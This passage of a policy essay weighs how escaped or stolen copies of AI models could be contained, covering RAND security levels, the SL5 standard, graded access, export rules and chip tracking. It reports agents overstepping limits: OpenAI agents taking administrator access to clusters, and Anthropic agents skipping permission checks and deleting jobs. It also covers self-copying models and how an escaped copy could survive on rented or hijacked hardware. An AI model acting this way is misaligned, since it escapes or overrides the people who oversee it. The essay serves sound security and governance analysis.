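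Legitimate rivals can also borrow money, sign long contracts and rely on the courts to enforce them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one SpaceX data centre and part of another. No fraud operation could outbid a company spending that much.

The copy would face somewhat less competition in crime, because legitimate companies refuse the work, and it would pay no rent for hijacked chips. But it would compete for the same victims with human criminals, who can also download K3 and remove its refusals. Unlike the copy, they can collect cash or move house.

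The argument gives better reason to think an escaped copy would stay small than to think it would disappear. The five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the total in operation at about 16 million H100e, so even 10,000 H100e would be less than 0.1 per cent of it. A copy that needed so little could get it without outbidding Anthropic if it found a few owners willing to rent out hardware without checking who was using it. The number of such owners depends partly on how well cloud companies check their customers.

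### When the owner holds back

Leike's argument assumes that the owner uses its head start. A developer might decide that letting a model improve itself is too dangerous, while a thief goes ahead. Leike allowed for this by adding that the owner would need sufficient alignment techniques. Developers sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it delayed training runs after the July incident.

Whether a developer's pause helps a thief depends on the thief's hardware. By the growth equation, a state with 29 per cent of OpenAI's compute would take about two to three and a half times as long to make the same progress. To catch up on six months of OpenAI's progress, it would need OpenAI to pause for about five to fifteen months. A holder with 10,000 H100e would need at least six years. A long pause might therefore let a state catch up, but it would make little difference to a criminal group or an escaped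 system. If only one developer paused, the thief would still be behind all the others.

Competition for chips would probably continue during a pause, because developers that stopped training could use their chips to serve more customers. An escaped copy would benefit from the pause only if developers left a lot of hardware idle or rented it out cheaply.

### When harm doesn't require a lead

A copy can be dangerous without being competitive. A stronger model protects a hospital with old software only if someone uses that model to defend it. K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models, but it could attack some of AISI's simulated company networks cheaply.

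Such attacks may not take long. OpenAI's agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several of the site's clusters by 12 July. A holder that needs its chips for only two days has little reason to worry about rising rents or a police investigation that takes months. Leike made the same distinction, and thought that even an escaped model with outdated abilities could cause a lot of harm.

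In this case the argument doesn't need the sixth premise, and the fifth needs to hold for only a few days. But the copy doesn't need to improve itself either. Criminals can already do this kind of damage with weights they have downloaded.

### When models become much cheaper to run

If each instance of a model needed a tenth of the hardware, a criminal group could run ten times as many, but so could a leading laboratory, which would keep its advantage. The price of ordinary AI work would also fall, so an escaped copy wouldn't earn more from it. Running costs are already falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

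A copy of K3 needs a data-centre machine, which nearly always has an owner who pays for the power and may notice a strange workload. If small models keep catching up with the best ones within about a year, a model as capable as K3 could run on a gaming computer by the middle of 2027. It would then be much easier for a copy to survive, because the authorities would have to search homes and small offices as well as data centres, and each copy would use too little power to stand out.

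Those gaming computers would still be badly suited to training a large model together, because they would have to exchange huge amounts of data over home internet connections. The copies could share better harnesses and small sets of fine-tuned weights, but they would probably have to wait for a company to publish a new base model.

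## Proposals to restrict access to weights

Nobody can reliably recall a copy of a model's weights once it has left the developer, and cheaper hardware would make copies even harder to find. Proposals about weights therefore try to keep them with the developer, or to let people use a model without having its weights. These proposals matter most against states, because a state with its own data centres could use a stolen model for research straight away, while a criminal group could do little to improve it.

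### RAND's five security levels

Most of this debate uses vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report focuses on weights because they are valuable and comparatively easy to guard. A file of a terabyte or more is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

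RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted into nine groups. Many are threats to any company, such as outdated software, stolen passwords, and forgotten copies in less secure places. Some involve suppliers, and some involve staff who are bribed or blackmailed. A few, including distillation, are specific to AI. The list also includes armed break-ins. Criminals or states have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other kinds of target. A defence against one method often doesn't work against another. For example, encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the key.

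The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. They then asked the experts to estimate how likely each class would be to succeed by each route in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. The experts judged eight routes probably impossible for the three weakest classes but possible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

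The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones. RAND also warns that the public record understates what states can do, because most of their operations never come to light. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes a case that became public, in which US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several agencies' systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks.

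RAND's five security levels match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular updates, basic access rules |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a log of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
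| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Central storage, restricted interfaces for staff, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, extremely trusted suppliers |

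An early step in RAND's proposals is to store fewer copies of the weights, because the developer has to defend every place that holds one. The next is to limit staff access. Most researchers need to run a model or train it further, but few need to read the weight file. At RAND's security level 3 (SL3), they work through software that lets them do their jobs but makes copying the weights difficult. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to improve the software interfaces so that fewer people need direct access.

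The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could have a point, because the protection a limit gives depends on how much text a system needs to send. Lambda's two machines running Kimi K3 wrote 298 tokens a second, or about 1.2 kilobytes of text. If hardware capped their outgoing data at that rate, sending out the model's 1.56-terabyte download would take about 41 years. But a service with 100,000 chips sends out over 6,000 times as much text, and at that combined rate the file could be sent out in about two and a half days. A tight limit therefore suits a research cluster or a single machine much better than the outer boundary of a large public service.

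The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 75 per cent of attempts, four would stop 94 per cent and eight would stop 99.6 per cent. Real layers are rarely so independent, since one trusted administrator may be able to get through several.

RAND's experts disagreed most about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

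### What SL5 would require years in advance

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies' security staff and government specialists, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The group released its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March.

The group assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it, but isn't asking them to work under SL5 conditions today. The draft covers the parts that would take much longer than six months to prepare.

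Buildings are one such part. The draft adapts the US government's construction rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. These call for unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out, and entrances with two interlocking doors. A developer can't add all of this to a working data centre at short notice.

Chips with the necessary protections also take years to develop. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. SL5 requires chips that keep the decrypted weights out of reach even of someone who controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to it. Current products don't meet this requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on a separate processor for this protection. Chipmakers settle their designs years before production, so a developer that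 waits until it needs the feature will be too late to request it.

A developer must also build a vetted workforce. The draft proposes five grades of staff. Only people in the highest grade could enter the secure areas unescorted, and only in groups of two or more. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a state's spies and think the government may have to help.

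Within the isolated network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and signed could run there. Physical limits on bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving over the network even if every other defence failed. Larger amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that is close to fully automating its AI research. They expect a leading model to be worth more to its developer at that stage for internal research than for sales to customers. Since that research would take place inside the isolated network, the developer would lose less by isolating the model than it would today. The draft allows AI systems to design experiments and run them in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a laboratory could continue automated research under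 SL5.

The same barriers would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out. The draft treats such a model as an insider threat but leaves measures aimed specifically at it to later versions. This gap looks urgent because, four months after the draft appeared, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Security on this scale would slow research. Programmers could no longer write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) added that government clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart also said that strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a remote site in the desert. Thiergart left open whether a laboratory could run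 models at all under SL5. Under the 2026 draft, a laboratory could run them for internal work, but an isolated network still can't serve the public.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report, expects companies to spend too little on security if left to themselves, because a developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model could do, and one that spends heavily while its competitors don't will fall behind. Nevo wants the US government to pay for small secure facilities that can run finished models but not train new ones, and then for full-scale data centres. The government would own these and companies would help to run them, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

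Nevo answers the objection that security would slow research by saying that developing security tools causes no delay until someone uses them. That is a good reason to start work on buildings and chips now, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide when to accept the delay, and a laboratory in a close race may keep putting that decision off.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

Even perfect protection for weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It identifies 44 routes by which algorithmic insights can leak and defines another five levels of protection, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

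An insight may be spread across code, meeting notes, chat messages, experimental results and the memories of dozens of people. A thief who wants K3's weights has to move more than a terabyte of data, but a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to reveal an insight. Limits on outgoing data are one of the strongest defences for weights, but they are almost useless for protecting insights.

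The attacker may not need much skill either. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that exploiting people or a company's careless habits is highly feasible for every class of attacker. An employee may accidentally give something away at a conference. Employees also steal deliberately, and Thiergart mentioned in a talk a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

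The main defence is compartmentalisation, which gives each person, system and team only the knowledge their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and divided networks. ISL4 and ISL5 require isolated facilities and intensive vetting, and may restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

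Compartmentalisation interferes with research more than locking down the weights does. Researchers make progress partly by hearing what failed on other teams, and a company that stops these conversations will repeat experiments and miss combinations of ideas. Compartmentalisation would also make it harder for outsiders, and perhaps for the company's own safety staff, to learn what its models can do.

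Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't tell companies which insights deserve this treatment. A developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That could make sense against criminals, but it makes less sense against a state, which has the chips to use stolen methods. Algorithmic progress has roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so a state that stole two years' worth of methods could in principle get about eight times as much from the chips it already had.

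Even a developer concerned mainly with protecting its methods has to secure its weights, because others can learn some of those methods from the finished model.

### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at" that level. Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

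Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is reasonable, since outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret, but also weaknesses. Anthropic's own account of its security is similar to RAND's.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer, including itself, could stop those attackers. This scope roughly matches RAND's boundary between SL3 and SL4. Anthropic may fall slightly below that boundary, because SL3 also covers insiders and Anthropic excludes the most sophisticated ones.

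A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reviews the ten controls Anthropic listed for its weights. The controls fall at different RAND security levels. Hardware security keys first appear at SL2, approval by two people and automated detection of unusual activity at SL3, and strict lists of permitted programs at SL4. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, which RAND places at SL4 if hardware enforces the limit. A company can have several SL4 controls and still not meet SL3, because each level requires every measure in the levels below. The public version of Anthropic's report omits the company's caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

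The report also describes an incident that an outside assessor could hardly have found. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and none of the agents were under automated monitoring. Staff noticed only after one of them deleted many computing jobs. Nobody stole any weights, but SL3 is supposed to catch insiders, and these agents were acting as insiders.

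Progress seems to have been slow. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Nineteen months later, the two best-known laboratories were still at about SL3, although different people made the two estimates and may have applied the scale differently. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the whole industry in the third version of its safety policy, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes, but has not met that standard itself.

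Current security is thus best suited to keeping weights from criminals, who could do least to improve a stolen model.

Some people doubt that catching up on security is worth the cost when rivals are only months behind. This objection is strong for released models, because the public can soon download equally good ones, but weaker for models that a company keeps to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anyone who stole it would get a model that no customer could buy, and perhaps a better research assistant than any rival had.

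A lead of a few months would also matter more if AI made research much faster. Thiergart adds that a rival that has caught up has little reason to steal but a strong reason to sabotage, and most defences against theft also work against sabotage. The objection is therefore a reason not to spend heavily on protecting a model that will soon be ordinary, but only a weak reason not to prepare buildings and chips for models that a laboratory might use to automate its research in 2028.

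### Graded access

In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a middle option between publishing a model and hiding it. Developers would let people use powerful systems but control what each user can do with them, and would prevent users from modifying or reverse-engineering them. He thought this would work best through cloud services, where the weights stay on the developer's machines. OpenAI had already offered GPT-3 this way.

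Anthropic now varies the controls by user, for example by offering Claude Fable to the general public and Claude Mythos to approved users. In the current versions, according to the company's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable's strongest safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

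Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes how an earlier model, Fable 5, handled risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. The system could block a request, pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. The company can also change which requests it blocks. For example, Fable 5 blocked general users from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic allows this with Fable 5.1, as it does with Opus 5.

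Anthropic has already had one failure of restricted access. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key had let them use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors could no longer use the model once they lost the key.

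Graded access depends on good security for weights, and it also makes theft more tempting. As developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, people who want an unrestricted model have fewer ways to get one without stealing it. Anthropic gives this as one reason it expects protecting weights to get harder.

Critics also object that a private company decides who may use the most capable version. Forrester points out that Anthropic sets the limits for security teams around the world with no real public oversight. Large companies can apply, prove who they are and wait for approval, but a volunteer who maintains important free software may find this difficult. The government can also influence the decision, as it did when it told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. If a company keeps its best models for its own use, even approved customers fall behind it.

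Stricter security would make this concentration worse. Few companies could afford an SL5 facility, and if the government built one, officials would gain a say in who used the most capable models. Outside evaluators and published rules for admission would help, but neither would give users the independence of having their own weights. Giving up that independence seems justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The case for restricting access is weaker when people can already download a similar model. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos in April 2026, some researchers told Fortune that smaller open models might already be able to do much of what it did.

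### Export rules

Governments can also forbid companies to send weights abroad. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put model weights under American export controls for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have moved weights to most places without a licence if they met certain security conditions. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model.

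The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The administration said the rule would stifle innovation and, by treating dozens of countries as second-tier, damage relations with them. Most of the controversy concerned the rule's limits on chips.

The threshold for weights would have become outdated in any case. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would take about an eighth as much compute in December 2026 as in January 2025, when the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K3 took only about a fifth of the threshold to train, if the earlier guess about its training data is right. A government would have to lower the figure regularly or judge models by what they can do. In 2026, the US government instead named specific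 models when it temporarily placed export controls on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

Export rules can prevent a company from selling its weights or storing them in a country where the local government might seize them, but they don't stop thieves, who ignore licensing requirements. The security conditions might have been the most useful part of the American rule, because they would have given companies a commercial reason to protect weights held overseas.

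On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

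Both governments thus proposed to restrict private transfers of weights while leaving room for publication, which spreads them much further. The Chinese exemption has bigger consequences, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft came out. The simplified licences would still let officials refuse a release. K3.1 Pro can no longer be recalled, but if officials began to refuse the most capable models, the weights of its successors might never be published. People who wanted newer weights might then have to turn to American models like Amazon's Ergo, which trails the best closed models by nearly twice as long as K3.1 Pro does.

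## Proposals to restrict access to compute

A government can count the chips that run a model because they are physical objects, but no export rule can stop people from copying the model's weights. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another at the same time, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same weights.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large AI projects are easy to detect, because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. A seller can refuse to supply a chip. Officials can measure computing power and check what companies report. The fourth property is that very few companies make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines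 that print them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 per cent of the advanced chips that outside customers ordered, and NVIDIA has designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates a trained model high only on concentration of supply, because few developers can make one, and that advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights.

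Their argument is mainly about training. They accept that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so the machines running it are extremely hard to find, and they therefore argue for regulating development before any copies exist. Once a copy is out, control over chips can still limit how many instances its holder runs and how large the holder's experiments are.

### Export controls on chips

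The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 it both relaxed and tightened its restrictions. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the rules for certain chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, from the generation before Blackwell. Under the revision, BIS reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that American supply is sufficient, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and meet requirements on customer checks and remote access. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude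 that the H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a short-term shortage of compute. The policy was also supposed to keep these companies dependent on American designs, but it doesn't seem to have changed China's push to replace those designs.

Congress is close to tightening export controls on chips. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes three bills on chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. Members of both parties support the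 package. NVIDIA has long argued for looser controls, and in 2025 it led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a similar measure from the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the new text within days.

Kimi K3's minimum hardware is eight B300s or sixteen B200s, which are Blackwell chips. Someone who already has the weights could probably run the model without Blackwell chips, though more slowly, because K3 barely fits in the memory of eight B300s and sixteen H200s have about as much. An export ban mainly slows the growth of a state's compute, since the state keeps the chips it already owns. If controls left China with half the compute it would otherwise have had in a few years, it could run only half as many instances of a stolen model. By the growth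 equation, its research would take 1.4 to 2 times as long.

The obvious objection to restricting access to compute is that chips can be smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If the chips were H100s, they supplied 25 times as much compute as a criminal group could rent for $10 million a year.

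Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and that people will get around any single point of control. This seems too pessimistic about states. A state needs hundreds of thousands of chips to compete with a leading laboratory, so a control that lets some chips through can still hold it back. But a criminal group can run K3 on one stolen server.

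### Checking where chips are

BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export. The Chip Security Act is meant to fix this, and the method that has attracted most interest relies on the limit that the speed of light sets on signals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in it, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. A round trip over fibre to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the method works unless someone extracts the key and answers from a machine in Singapore.

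Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timed replies with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways to locate a chip. They wanted an accurate, secure method that regulators could verify and repeat. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections met these criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. They still see serious limitations in timed replies and recommend inspections as a follow-up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal, also found that software alone could probably verify chips' locations fairly cheaply.

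Chipmakers have given mixed signals about whether they can track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

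The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a tracking mechanism on exported chips, and would let it choose among several, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a company expecting an inspection can move incriminating equipment away beforehand. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by arriving at short notice. The deadline also matters if AI improves as fast as some forecasters expect, because smugglers would have another year to stockpile untracked chips.

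A more fundamental objection is that a chip's location doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters can answer that a chip in the wrong country is still a useful lead. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, adds that regulators who can detect diversion can approve more exports, and that the timed replies don't allow the government to spy on users.

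This objection is much more serious for copied weights than for smuggled chips. A criminal group that rents a server in a permitted country would pass every location check. So would a model running on a hijacked server, because the server has not moved. Sastry and colleagues discuss a stronger option, hardware that an authority can restrict remotely. That could stop a copy running on a known set of chips, but anyone who gained control of the remote controls could also shut down other people's data centres.

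### Checks on people who rent chips

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. In November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to restrict this. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect on the 19th without the usual period for public comment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

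Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, chip factories and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those countries can qualify for an exemption. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get the new licences. The defence bill would also require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the policy.

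Other proposals rely on cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues suggest that these companies identify their customers, as banks do, and report very large uses of compute to regulators. Applying these rules to a few firms could cover much of the industry, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the bill in June to stop China from renting chips it isn't allowed to buy, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

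Customer checks are probably the most useful of these measures against a criminal group or an escaped system, because both may have to rent compute. But the November rule would not cover most of these cases. It applies to companies that come from particular countries and use a lot of compute, and a criminal group could register a company elsewhere and rent a single server. The $10 million group from the earlier example could afford about 18 servers and rent each one from a different provider.

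A check aimed at such groups would have to cover rentals as small as a single eight-chip machine. Renting one full time costs about $47,000 a month at Hyperstack's price, so an identity check would affect few hobbyists. It would raise the risk for criminals who pay with stolen cards or hide behind front companies, though a patient group could still forge its documents. It would not stop a copy of a model running on hijacked hardware, because the registered customer is genuine. Finding that copy would depend on someone noticing unusual activity.

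### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the comparison with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines several of these measures into a national security plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to uranium, which governments control because it is the hardest ingredient of a nuclear weapon to get.

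Their nonproliferation plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, which they think is in every state's interest, including rivals'. It relies on three kinds of security:

- Compute security means that states know where high-end chips are. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories, add location features to chips, tell allies about suspicious deliveries and verify that owners have really retired old chips.
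- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI security means safeguards that detect and refuse harmful requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

If someone steals a model's weights, information security and most other safeguards have already failed, and only control over compute still applies to the copy. The plan's attention to retired chips therefore makes sense, since an A100 from 2020 was enough for the self-copying Qwen model in Palisade's tests.

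The comparison with uranium is weakest for small holders of compute. A bomb takes kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses, so inspectors can treat almost any missing quantity as suspicious. K3 requires eight chips of a kind that companies buy in huge numbers for ordinary business. The world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to nearly 900,000 such eight-chip servers, so an accounting system accurate to 99.9 per cent could lose track of about 900.

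To restrain great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" rather than nonproliferation. A state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by a strike on its data centres. The threat could apply to a state that was improving a stolen model, because the state would need large data centres that others could find. The threat might also provoke a war, and it has little relevance to a criminal group with one server.

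No government has adopted the whole plan, although the Chip Security Act would put part of it into law.

### Duties triggered by training compute

The measures above control who gets chips, while other laws use the amount of compute in a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

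California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest of them must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold and also required companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

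Neither law bans training above its threshold, and the thresholds matter mostly before a model spreads. If the earlier guess about K3's training data is right, training K3 took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A thief who took K3 before its release would have ignored both laws. Even a law-abiding company that modified K3 would rarely trigger new European duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as the model's new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For K3 that is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,600 times the compute used by the year's fine-tuning project on one server.

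Like the American export threshold for weights, these thresholds cover less as training methods improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today has some dangerous ability. The table shows how much compute the same ability would take in later years. The last column assumes, as before, that one eight-chip server can do 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training a year, and that it has enough memory to train the model.

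| Years from now | Compute for the same ability (FLOP) | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 43 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 19 months |

After three years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with one twenty-seventh of the compute and would not have to notify the Commission, because the training compute would be below the threshold. The true rate may be lower than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the developer would need 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. At the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for small-scale training, it would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

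The Commission can change its threshold, but lowering it to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would also cover many developers whose older methods produce much weaker models from the same compute. It could instead judge models by their abilities, but these are harder to measure than compute, and nobody knows them for certain until after training.

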